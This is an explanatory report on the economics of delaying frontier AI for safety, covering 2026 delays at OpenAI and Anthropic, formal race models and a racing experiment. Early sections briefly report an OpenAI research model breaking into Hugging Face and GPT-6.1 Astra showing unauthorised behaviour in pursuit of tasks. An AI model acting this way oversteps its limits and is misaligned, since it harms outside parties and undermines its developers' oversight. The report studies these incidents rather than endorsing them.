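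In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier that month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It was more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, the delay probably cost OpenAI less than delaying the original model would have.

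### The delays of 2026

OpenAI's August slowdown was the first time it had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in by pausing training for two weeks and stopping research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It reviewed each run before letting it resume. Many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI gave safety work priority in the move to more secure systems, so other research had to wait longer.

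OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. A spokesperson told Fortune only that Astra's launch had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". Forlini reports that experts estimated OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the break-in. The delay probably cost more. If a new model raises OpenAI's sales by 5%, as in the earlier example, a three-week delay postpones about $115 million in sales. The true figure could be lower, because the chip shortage limited how many customers OpenAI could serve after the launch.

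OpenAI's pause did not require its rivals to wait. Days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic said its safeguards were strong enough that it did not need to stop work on its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that the two companies could end up on different launch schedules.

In September, Altman said that giving more attention to safety would have a cost but would be worth it to preserve confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Brockman told Stratechery that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". Neither quantified the effect. Altman had also raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals, which would reduce the ground a company loses to competitors by slowing down.

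On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

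When development is faster, each week of delay loses more progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks of work means losing about as much progress as 12 weeks would have in 2025. Anthropic probably won't lose all of that progress, because its staff can prepare data and run smaller experiments in the meantime, and the chips reserved for training can be used for other work.

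*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had already delayed some launches of finished models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough. It had also limited its employees' use of another frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its controls. A week of delay after training costs more than a week of delay before it, because the company has already paid for the model and could be using or selling it.

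### What the share price can tell

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day of the announcement and closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45. The rise has several possible explanations besides investors rewarding caution.

Investors received several pieces of news at once. Amodei's essay also covered the staff moves and proposed new laws, and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anyone who believed the rumours might have bought shares because Anthropic's model seemed stronger than they had thought. Others may have been relieved because they had feared a longer delay or a serious accident. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

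Anthropic's shares had also been trading only since 19 November, and less than two weeks is too short to establish how much they normally move in a day. Economists who study the effect of an announcement usually estimate how a share would have moved that day without it, then compare the gap between the estimated and actual moves with the share's normal daily swings. A 7% rise would be remarkable if the share normally moved 1% a day, but not if it normally moved 6%.

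The rise is at most weak evidence against the idea that investors will punish any delay for safety. Even a well-measured rise would show only what investors expected to gain. It would not measure the effects on users who had to wait for the model or on people the delay might have protected.

### What early release can teach

OpenAI has long argued that some faults appear only when many people use a model. Its experience with GPT-3, a language model it launched in 2020, supports this. Before the launch, its researchers had written a great deal about political disinformation. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company reported that it had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. One was spam for dubious medical products, which OpenAI had either not foreseen or not expected to be so common.

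Arithmetic helps to explain why use finds faults that tests miss. If a fault appears in a fraction r of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have a 9.5% chance of seeing it. A public service with 10 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases on the first day.

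By the same formula, a limited release with 300,000 conversations has a 95% chance of revealing the fault and would produce about three cases. The company learns nearly as much about this fault while exposing far fewer people to it. In practice, though, someone has to notice the fault, and the selected users may not behave like the public. Testing with a few hundred security experts, for example, won't show how a model affects lonely teenagers.

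Early release is a good way to learn about faults that are visible, minor and reversible. OpenAI could restore an older version of GPT-4o within about a day after users complained about its flattery. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, withdrawing it afterwards doesn't undo the harm. A company that launches early to learn needs monitoring good enough to notice trouble and managers willing to withdraw the model, or it will learn little while the public bears the risk.

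Delay also withholds benefits, which in cybersecurity include safety. Brockman argues that defenders have a limited time to use new AI abilities before attackers get them. Brockman thinks defenders lost some of that time because of the instinct to restrict such models tightly after Mythos. OpenAI sells these models, so it gains if people accept the argument. Brockman also conceded that defenders would have achieved less with the weaker models of a few months earlier. Still, when a dangerous ability also helps with defence, a company that gives too few defenders access wastes some of the time it gained by being cautious.

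Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar case. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), he called the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warned that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The argument supports rapid work on defence and early access for defenders. It gives much less reason to hurry a general launch, because attackers would get access on the same day as defenders.

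### When safety work pays for itself

Some safety work also improves the product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes versions of GPT-3 trained on people's judgements of which answers were most helpful, truthful and harmless. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest model, the main stage of this training took less than 2% of the computing power used to pre-train GPT-3. The training made the models worse at some standard tests, a loss known as an alignment tax, though changing the training method recovered much of it. Methods like this soon became a normal part of building a chatbot because customers could see the improvement.

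Safety work on agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, could have the same commercial benefit. A business that lets a model use its email and files is harmed directly if the model exceeds its authority. The persistence that worried OpenAI in GPT-6.1 Astra appeals to customers, but not when the model does something its user never allowed. Fixing that behavior before launch protects both paying customers and outsiders.

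Safety work can also prevent expensive interruptions. OpenAI already had tools that could have detected its models' intentions before they broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a Chinese news report by 杨, says Pachocki explained that OpenAI hadn't used them in that evaluation because it underestimated the system. Monitoring the test might have added a fifth to its computing bill. After the break-in, OpenAI paused research for weeks.

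A safety measure pays for itself if

R + s × H > C

Here R is the extra profit from customers and staff who value safety, s × H is the company's own share of the harm avoided, and C is the full cost, including any delay. R can be substantial when customers and staff can see the difference. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a specific responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice after candidates told them this. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left OpenAI without the August pause. Neither gave figures, and Amodei is describing the success of Anthropic's founding strategy.

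A company is likely to gain little from running a filter against biological weapons. Customers see no benefit when the filter works, and a few have legitimate requests refused. The company's own share of the harm from an attack may also be small, since most victims would not be its customers. Lowering the filter's cost is a more dependable way to make it worth running than trying to increase the company's gain. Anthropic's classifiers required nearly a quarter more computing power in 2025, while their successor requires about 1% more.

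## How a rival changes the decision: models of the race

The company in the worked example had no competitors, so a week of testing cost it only a week's profit. With a rival, it can also lose customers permanently during that week, and skipping the testing may win it some of the rival's customers. Several researchers have modeled this problem mathematically. Most of their models describe a race to develop very powerful AI rather than the launch of an ordinary chatbot, and they rely on assumed numbers. We can still use them to trace how a competitor increases what a company loses by being cautious, and which policies would reduce that loss.

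### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

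A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The parameter e, for "enmity", ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For a company, e is roughly the share of the prize that the losers miss out on. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, differences in skill can be ten times as large as what a team would gain by dropping all its precautions.

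Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and in that case it has only added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

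s × e / µ = 1 / n, which gives s = µ / (e × n)

If the result is above 1, the teams take every precaution. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own project riskier.

Information about capability makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak can compensate by cutting safety. When every team knows everyone's capability, the result depends on the gap Δ between the best two. The second team can overtake only by lowering its safety to just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, so its expected payoff from winning is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). It gives up when s × e is no more than Δ, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/e and still win. If e is 1 and the gap is 0.3, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

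The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams cut back much on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With µ at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

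Frontier labs are probably closest to the bottom row of the table, since they publish their models' test scores and can try each other's products. In that case, the gap between the first and second labs matters more than the number of labs, and the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But the teams in this model choose only once, so none can slow down in response to another slowing down.

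### Racing for something not worth winning

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides a limited budget between speed, which raises its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

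When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. If the firm stays out, its rivals carry on and the risk of catastrophe is 40%. If it joins, the risk rises to 42%, but the firm has a one-in-three chance of a prize worth 60 if there is no catastrophe.

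Staying out: −0.40 × 100 = −40

Joining: −0.42 × 100 + 0.58 × 60 / 3 = −30.4

The firm joins the race even though certain victory would be worth −7.2 (0.58 × 60 − 0.42 × 100), because letting a rival win would be worse. If every firm stayed out, each would get 0.

A larger catastrophe does little to change this. Joining raises the risk only from 40% to 42%, so the firm would stay out only if it stood to lose more than 580 in a catastrophe. If joining added nothing to the risk, no loss would be large enough to keep it out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this extreme result for the timing of a launch. The catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the decision and deters nobody. It cancels out only if a firm has no effect on the danger, but a frontier lab that is one of three or four has some effect.

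Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that limiting resources such as chips can backfire. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the number of firms is above the critical number, it also makes a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives. When the number is below it, a catastrophe becomes less likely, because firms can do more safety work as well as move faster. A government that restricted chips in a market with few labs could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Even given the model, it is quite uncertain whether this is a good idea, since fewer competitors could also mean higher prices and fewer useful products.

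A firm can sometimes slow its rivals by promising to go slower itself. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should respond to a convincing commitment by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off. The commitment has to be hard to break, because a firm has more to gain by speeding up once its rivals have slowed down. A government project that put safety first could also slow private firms.

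The same reasoning suggests a self-interested motive for AI companies to ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita points out that they may want common rules to relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals, as well as out of concern for the public.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much a common rule could slow a race between three labs. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from a model that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research on making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

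Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up, and a year of safety research removes nearly two-thirds of the danger of every later model. But the labs also spend more months running dangerous models. In most of the cases Gan considers, the benefit of the research outweighs the risk from those extra months.

Each lab tries to maximise

e^(−H) × e^(−r × T) × (Π × p + B)

H is the hazard from all the labs, added up over the takeoff period, and e^(−H) is the probability of no catastrophe. T is the number of months the lab takes to finish, and r is its monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which measures how much it prefers to get money sooner. Π is a prize for commercial leadership, p is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is what the lab is worth without it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

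Labs that finish earlier are more likely to win the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ, the sensitivity of the contest, is 0.075. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish at the same time has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a one-third chance if all three finish together.

Let V be the amount of hazard that the industry avoids if every lab takes one more month. A common rule that serves the labs' joint interest accepts the month if V is at least r, because the prize goes to one of them whatever the speed. A lab deciding alone makes a different calculation:

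1. If it slows by a month, it removes only its own share of the hazard, V / N, where N is the number of labs.
2. It loses r through later income, plus κ × (N − 1) × π / N through worse odds of winning. Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which Gan sets at half.
3. Multiplying both sides by N, it accepts the month only if V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

With three labs, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A month of delay must therefore remove 33 times as much hazard to persuade a racing lab as to justify a common rule. The gap arises because the contest rewards a lab for getting ahead and because each lab ignores the danger it creates for the others, which is an externality. The table shows what happens without one or both of these causes.

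| Situation | Research share of computing | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, a research share of 0.06% is less of a halt than it looks. By the end of 69 months, it would amount to more than three times the research computing that a racing lab starts with.

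The contest's share of the danger depends on whether it is removed before or after labs have to count all the hazard they add. A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first achieves 63 of them, or 91%. If labs first have to count all their hazard, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. A claim that the contest causes "over 90%" of the danger is therefore true only if the contest is removed first. Its share averages 65% across the two orders. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard behaves as if every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

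### What the numbers rest on

These figures describe an illustrative scenario and don't estimate the real danger or speed of any lab. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into research and then chose κ to produce that result, so the model can't be evidence that the contest is that strong.

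If the race carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Removing the contest accounts for 69% of this reduction if it is done first, 20% if it is done second and 44% on average, so the externality becomes the larger cause. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%. When the probability is below about 12%, the model can explain a race at half of all computing power without the contest.

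The largest assumption may be that time makes AI safer. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, they would not slow down even under a common rule, because delay would only add months of danger. The 69 months are also the best choice for the labs rather than for society. Gan leaves out consumer surplus, the labs' income from customers along the way, and everyone else's losses in a catastrophe.

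### One careful lab, and audits without a speed limit

If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06% by itself, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Most of the fall comes from the cut in the careful lab's own third of the hazard, since the probability would have fallen to about 61% even if the other two had not reacted.

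When one lab holds back a little, its rivals slow down if the prize is large enough relative to the other value the labs hold, and speed up if it is smaller. Gan's main case lies exactly on the boundary. The promise to go slower that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues recommend therefore looks less dependable, at least when only one lab makes it.

A promise by all three labs would not hold either, unless someone enforced it. At the speed set by the common rule, another month of delay removes just enough hazard to meet the rule's 0.25% threshold. A lab deciding alone requires 8.3%, so each would do better by speeding up again.

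Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. The accord leaves every lab's reward for speed unchanged, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. If audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing, the labs would respond by putting the rest of their computing into capability research, raising it from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%.

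The labs speed up because safety work has already removed some of the hazard that delay would have reduced. They also speed up if safety research becomes 25% more productive, so the probability falls only to 66%, instead of the 63% it would reach at an unchanged speed.

Audits that don't slow the race could still be very valuable. The fall from 75% to 54% is larger than what a single lab achieves by almost stopping. The model also contains no auditors, so it can't show whether audits would find dangerous faults or persuade a lab to spend more on safety.

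Gan finds one other arrangement that produces the same speed as the common rule, in which every lab immediately publishes all its discoveries about capabilities. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would make the technology they all share more dangerous. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely, and publishing also helps foreign competitors, which the model does not include.

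### When rivals can watch each other

In Gan's model, labs choose one speed and keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time in response to each other. The level of capability that society can handle, called the safety threshold, rises at speed g, on a scale where a firm's maximum development speed is 1. If either firm passes the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

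Two patterns can be stable. In racing, both firms always develop at full speed. In pacing, they advance only as fast as the threshold once they have reached it. Which is possible depends on h, the constant level of risk that would do as much damage to racing firms' profits as the changing risk they actually face:

| Level of risk | Stable patterns |
|---|---|
| h below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
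| h between the two limits | Both |
| h above (1 − g) × α | Pacing, but not racing |

Here 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gets by racing. When both firms advance together, profit grows at α − β, so below the lower limit they would rather race even if they trusted each other completely. When a firm advances alone, its profit grows at α. Above the upper limit, the danger is so great that a leading firm gains by slowing for a while, even if its rival never slows.

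When h is between the two limits, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the limits are 0.5 and 1 and h is 0.9. Two tied firms would each earn 0.40 in the model's units if both pace, compared with about 0.34 if both race. But a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 if it paces against a rival determined to race, instead of 0.3448 if it races too. The loss is only 1.5%, but it makes racing the better choice. A firm that expected its rival to pace would pace as well.

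*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related objection to the common view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing isn't in an actor's own interest, because it makes opponents more likely to race and has other drawbacks. Fudenberg and Koh's results support this when the risk is high enough. When the risk is low, profit-seeking firms race even if they are persuaded that the other side would cooperate.

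Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a rival sees a firm's new model only L months after the firm develops it, the firm can race unnoticed for L months and build a lead of L × (1 − g). When the threshold rises at half the maximum speed (g = 1/2), a six-month delay gives the firm a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. At middling levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to evaluators who work inside the company.

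In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, more information increases the danger. Their teams learn how close the race is and can respond only by cutting corners, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival is still holding back and can reward or punish it. Labs have both kinds of information. A public ranking mostly shows who is ahead, so it probably helps cooperation less than an inspector who can report that a lab has begun a larger training run.

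In the version with hidden progress, AI systems cause danger only after deployment. The break-in at Hugging Face is a clear exception, because an OpenAI research model with no planned launch played the main part in it. If hidden AI systems are dangerous too, secrecy is worse than it appears in that version.

### A race to launch

The models so far are about how fast companies develop AI, while Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when companies launch it. Two companies each have a finished product that may be unsafe. Each can launch now and learn from real use whether its product is safe, or test for one period and launch in the next. A company that launches a safe product first keeps a share k, more than half, of the later market.

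In an invented example, a safe product earns $100 million in each of two periods, an unsafe one costs the company $1.2 billion in liability, and 10% of products are unsafe. Testing finds every unsafe product. Before counting any later advantage, launching now has an expected value of 0.9 × $100 million − 0.1 × $1,200 million, or −$30 million, so a company without competitors waits.

With a rival, launching first also brings a larger share of the market later. If there is an 85.5% chance that both products are safe, the gain from this is

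G = (k − 0.5) × 0.855 × 100

If k is 90%, G is about $34 million, which is more than the $30 million loss, so each company launches at once, whatever the other does. If k is 80%, G is about $26 million and neither wants to be first. But a company that expects the other to launch would lose only $15 million by launching too, because the two would split the sales and the liability in the first period. Launching would still protect $26 million of its later sales. Both may therefore wait or both may launch, depending on what each expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, in which both launch, a race driven by "fear of missing out".

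When both launch immediately, neither gets ahead. Each is $15 million worse off than if both had waited, and the public is exposed to untested products. In this example, a rumour that a rival is about to launch could be enough to start the race.

Competition can also make companies launch too late. If testing is unreliable and the two products are similar, each company can wait for the other to launch first and learn from its mistakes. Choi and colleagues find that a moderate risk then leads to fewer early launches than would be best for the two companies together. Google learned something about the demand for chatbots by watching ChatGPT's first weeks before opening Bard to the public, but it soon became less cautious.

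Their rule for liability agrees with the earlier worked example. Without competition, a company's choice matches society's when it pays

L = D / (1 + C)

where D is the total harm and C is consumer surplus for each dollar of profit. If users gain as much as the company, the company should bear half the harm. With a rival, the right L is no longer enough, because each company still wants to launch before the other. Either the advantage of being first has to shrink, or a regulator may have to control launches directly.

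### When it makes sense to cooperate

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, little to lose if others don't cooperate, little to gain by cheating, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats. All five have a place in a single inequality. A company does better by being careful if

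p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here *p* is the probability that the company's rival will be careful. The company gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone rushes and *d* if both rush. Trust raises *p*, and the other conditions raise *a* and *b* or lower *c* and *d*.

Suppose a company's payoff is 10 if it and its rival are both careful (a), 2 if only the company is careful (b), 8 if only the rival is careful (c) and 4 if both rush (d). The company should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be. If a customer contract or a government grant protected careful companies from some of the loss, raising b to 3, a probability above one-third would be enough. But if c rose to 12, the company would do better by rushing even if it were certain its rival would be careful. Meetings and public pledges can raise p, the probability that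 the rival is careful, but they do little to lower c, which requires a smaller prize or a penalty for cheating.

Companies that cooperate in this way can agree on a minimum level of safety and still compete on price and quality.

### Three assumptions, and what customers can change

The models depend heavily on a large prize for coming first. In Gan's model, halving the sensitivity of the contest lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling it makes labs go at their maximum speed. Today's market looks more like a race without a finish line, since the lead changes every few months and many customers return to a company when it releases a better product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* notes that companies may still hurry in such a race, especially when they are close together, but that they have less reason to neglect safety if being first brings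 little advantage. The models are therefore a better guide to a lab that expects AGI to settle the contest for good than to one deciding whether to delay a chatbot update by two weeks.

The models of a development race also assume that a disaster harms every competitor. This fits a disaster that destroys the whole industry, but not a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, which may damage one company's reputation and send its customers to a rival. Choi and colleagues' model is closer to that case, because an unsafe product hurts only the company that launched it, and a rival whose product proves safe can take the whole market. A company that bears the harm alone has more reason to be careful, and so does a rival that can win the market by waiting. When the harm falls on outsiders, such as scam victims, both companies may lose little. These cases also lack the shared fear of disaster that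 makes pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Finally, most of the models treat safety as a loss of speed. Customers who reward safety weaken that trade-off. A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an idea of how much. Let a team's score be c − w × s, where w is the part of the cost of safety that remains after customers have rewarded it. When teams know nothing about capabilities, their safety level becomes

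s = µ / (w × e × n)

With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the probability of disaster is 60% if customers don't care about safety (w = 1). It falls to 20% if customers' preference for safety offsets half the competitive disadvantage of taking precautions, and to zero if it offsets 60%. In that last case the teams still race, but cutting corners no longer helps any of them win.

Companies' incentive to test depends partly on when customers learn that a product is safe. In Choi and colleagues' model, the only public proof of safety is a successful launch, and the larger market share k can represent a premium for a proven product. Customers who pay more for a proven product therefore give companies another reason to launch early. If customers could see trustworthy test results before a launch, the same preference would reward companies for taking the time to test.

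Customers also notice some dangers much more readily than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance for frontier AI, points out that safety and product quality are often hard to separate, so fierce competition should lead to considerable spending on preventing many kinds of accident. But it also argues that AI companies are neglecting the research needed to prevent a catastrophe, which no customer has yet experienced. For catastrophic risks, w stays close to 1, where the models predict the most dangerous race.

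## Does competition lower safety? Experiments and evidence from other markets

The race models assume that people cut back on safety when a rival threatens to get ahead. Researchers have tested this by paying volunteers to play a simplified race and by studying real markets in which some businesses face more competitors than others.

### A race for two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a technological race. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They then saw each other's choices. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was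 nine rounds.

Players earned a little in every round. Two Safe players got 1 unit each and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever had taken more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was

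q = m × (Unsafe choices / rounds played)

Here m is the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the player's group. With m at 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of a setback. Players who lost the race faced no such risk.

These rules give a player the following expected earnings, in units, if the race lasts exactly nine rounds:

| Choices during the race | m = 10% | m = 60% | m = 90% |
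|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once, the rival never | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| The rival chooses Unsafe once, the player never | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Each chooses Unsafe once | 59 | 56 | 54 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A half-step lead wins the whole prize, so choosing Unsafe once against a cautious rival greatly raises a player's expected earnings, even when the maximum risk, m, is 90%. If the rival has already chosen Unsafe once, the player can raise expected earnings from 9 to at least 54 by doing so too. The maximum risk greatly affects only players who choose Unsafe often.

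### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han pre-registered their main hypotheses, publicly recording them before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk to matter, and measured it beforehand by asking each person to pick one of six gambles. The safest paid 28 units for certain, and the riskiest paid either 2 or 70.

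The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time when the maximum risk was 90% and 55.8% of the time when it was 60%. Their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people behaved differently from what their original model predicted. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which in a simple comparison was significantly more than in the other two groups. But they played later than the others, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was not statistically significant. The results are therefore weak evidence that danger made players more careful, though it may well have done so.

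After finding no support for their main hypotheses, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. A rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice in the next round by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

This analysis was exploratory, and researchers who look at many patterns will find some by luck. The two players in a pair may also behave alike for reasons other than imitation. A separate, pre-registered type of regression allows for this by letting each pair have its own general tendency to choose Unsafe. In that regression, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the estimated odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would choose Unsafe by about a third, compared with 90% in the main regression. The smaller estimate also fell just short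 of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The players probably did respond to their rivals, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out the player's first choice in the race (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, a larger lead went with slightly more Unsafe choices. That doesn't rule out a fear of falling behind, because people get ahead in this game by choosing Unsafe, and those who like doing so may continue.

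Fernández Domingos and Han also built a simulation in which players copy strategies that earn more. It reproduces the broad differences between the groups, but the best-fitting version includes a lot of randomness. A player who sees that another strategy earns 50 units more copies it only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by pure chance. The good fit is therefore not much evidence that people were following the strategies in the simulation.

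### From players to companies

Every player in the experiment had a rival and every race had the same prize, so the experiment can't show whether competition makes people less careful than they would be alone. To test that, researchers could have some people play without a rival, or vary the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they kept competition constant, yet conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. That may be good advice, but it rests more on the race models than on their data.

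A game does have the advantage that researchers know how dangerous an Unsafe choice is and what a player gains from it. In a real launch, both are uncertain, and outsiders rarely see how much testing a company decided to skip.

Companies might be more or less careful than the players. A company has lawyers, a board and a reputation to protect, and it would lose far more than £2 in a serious accident. But the players bore all the danger themselves, while much of the harm from an AI model falls on outsiders. Labs also can't watch each other's safety decisions round by round. If people do match their rivals, making those decisions visible could make labs more cautious as well as more hasty, as Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests.

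### Scientists in a hurry

Structural biologists race to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins because the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. They deposit the structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which gives each one objective scores that are a good measure of its quality.

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein used this archive to test a simple model of how long scientists work on a project. Another month of work improves the result, but it also gives rivals another month to publish first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team would lose 20 points of credit if a rival published first. If the risk of that is 5% a month, the team loses one point on average by working an extra month, so the month is worthwhile only if it improves the result by more than one point. If the risk is 30%, the improvement has to be worth more than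 six points. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so Hill and Stein predicted that scientists would rush them most.

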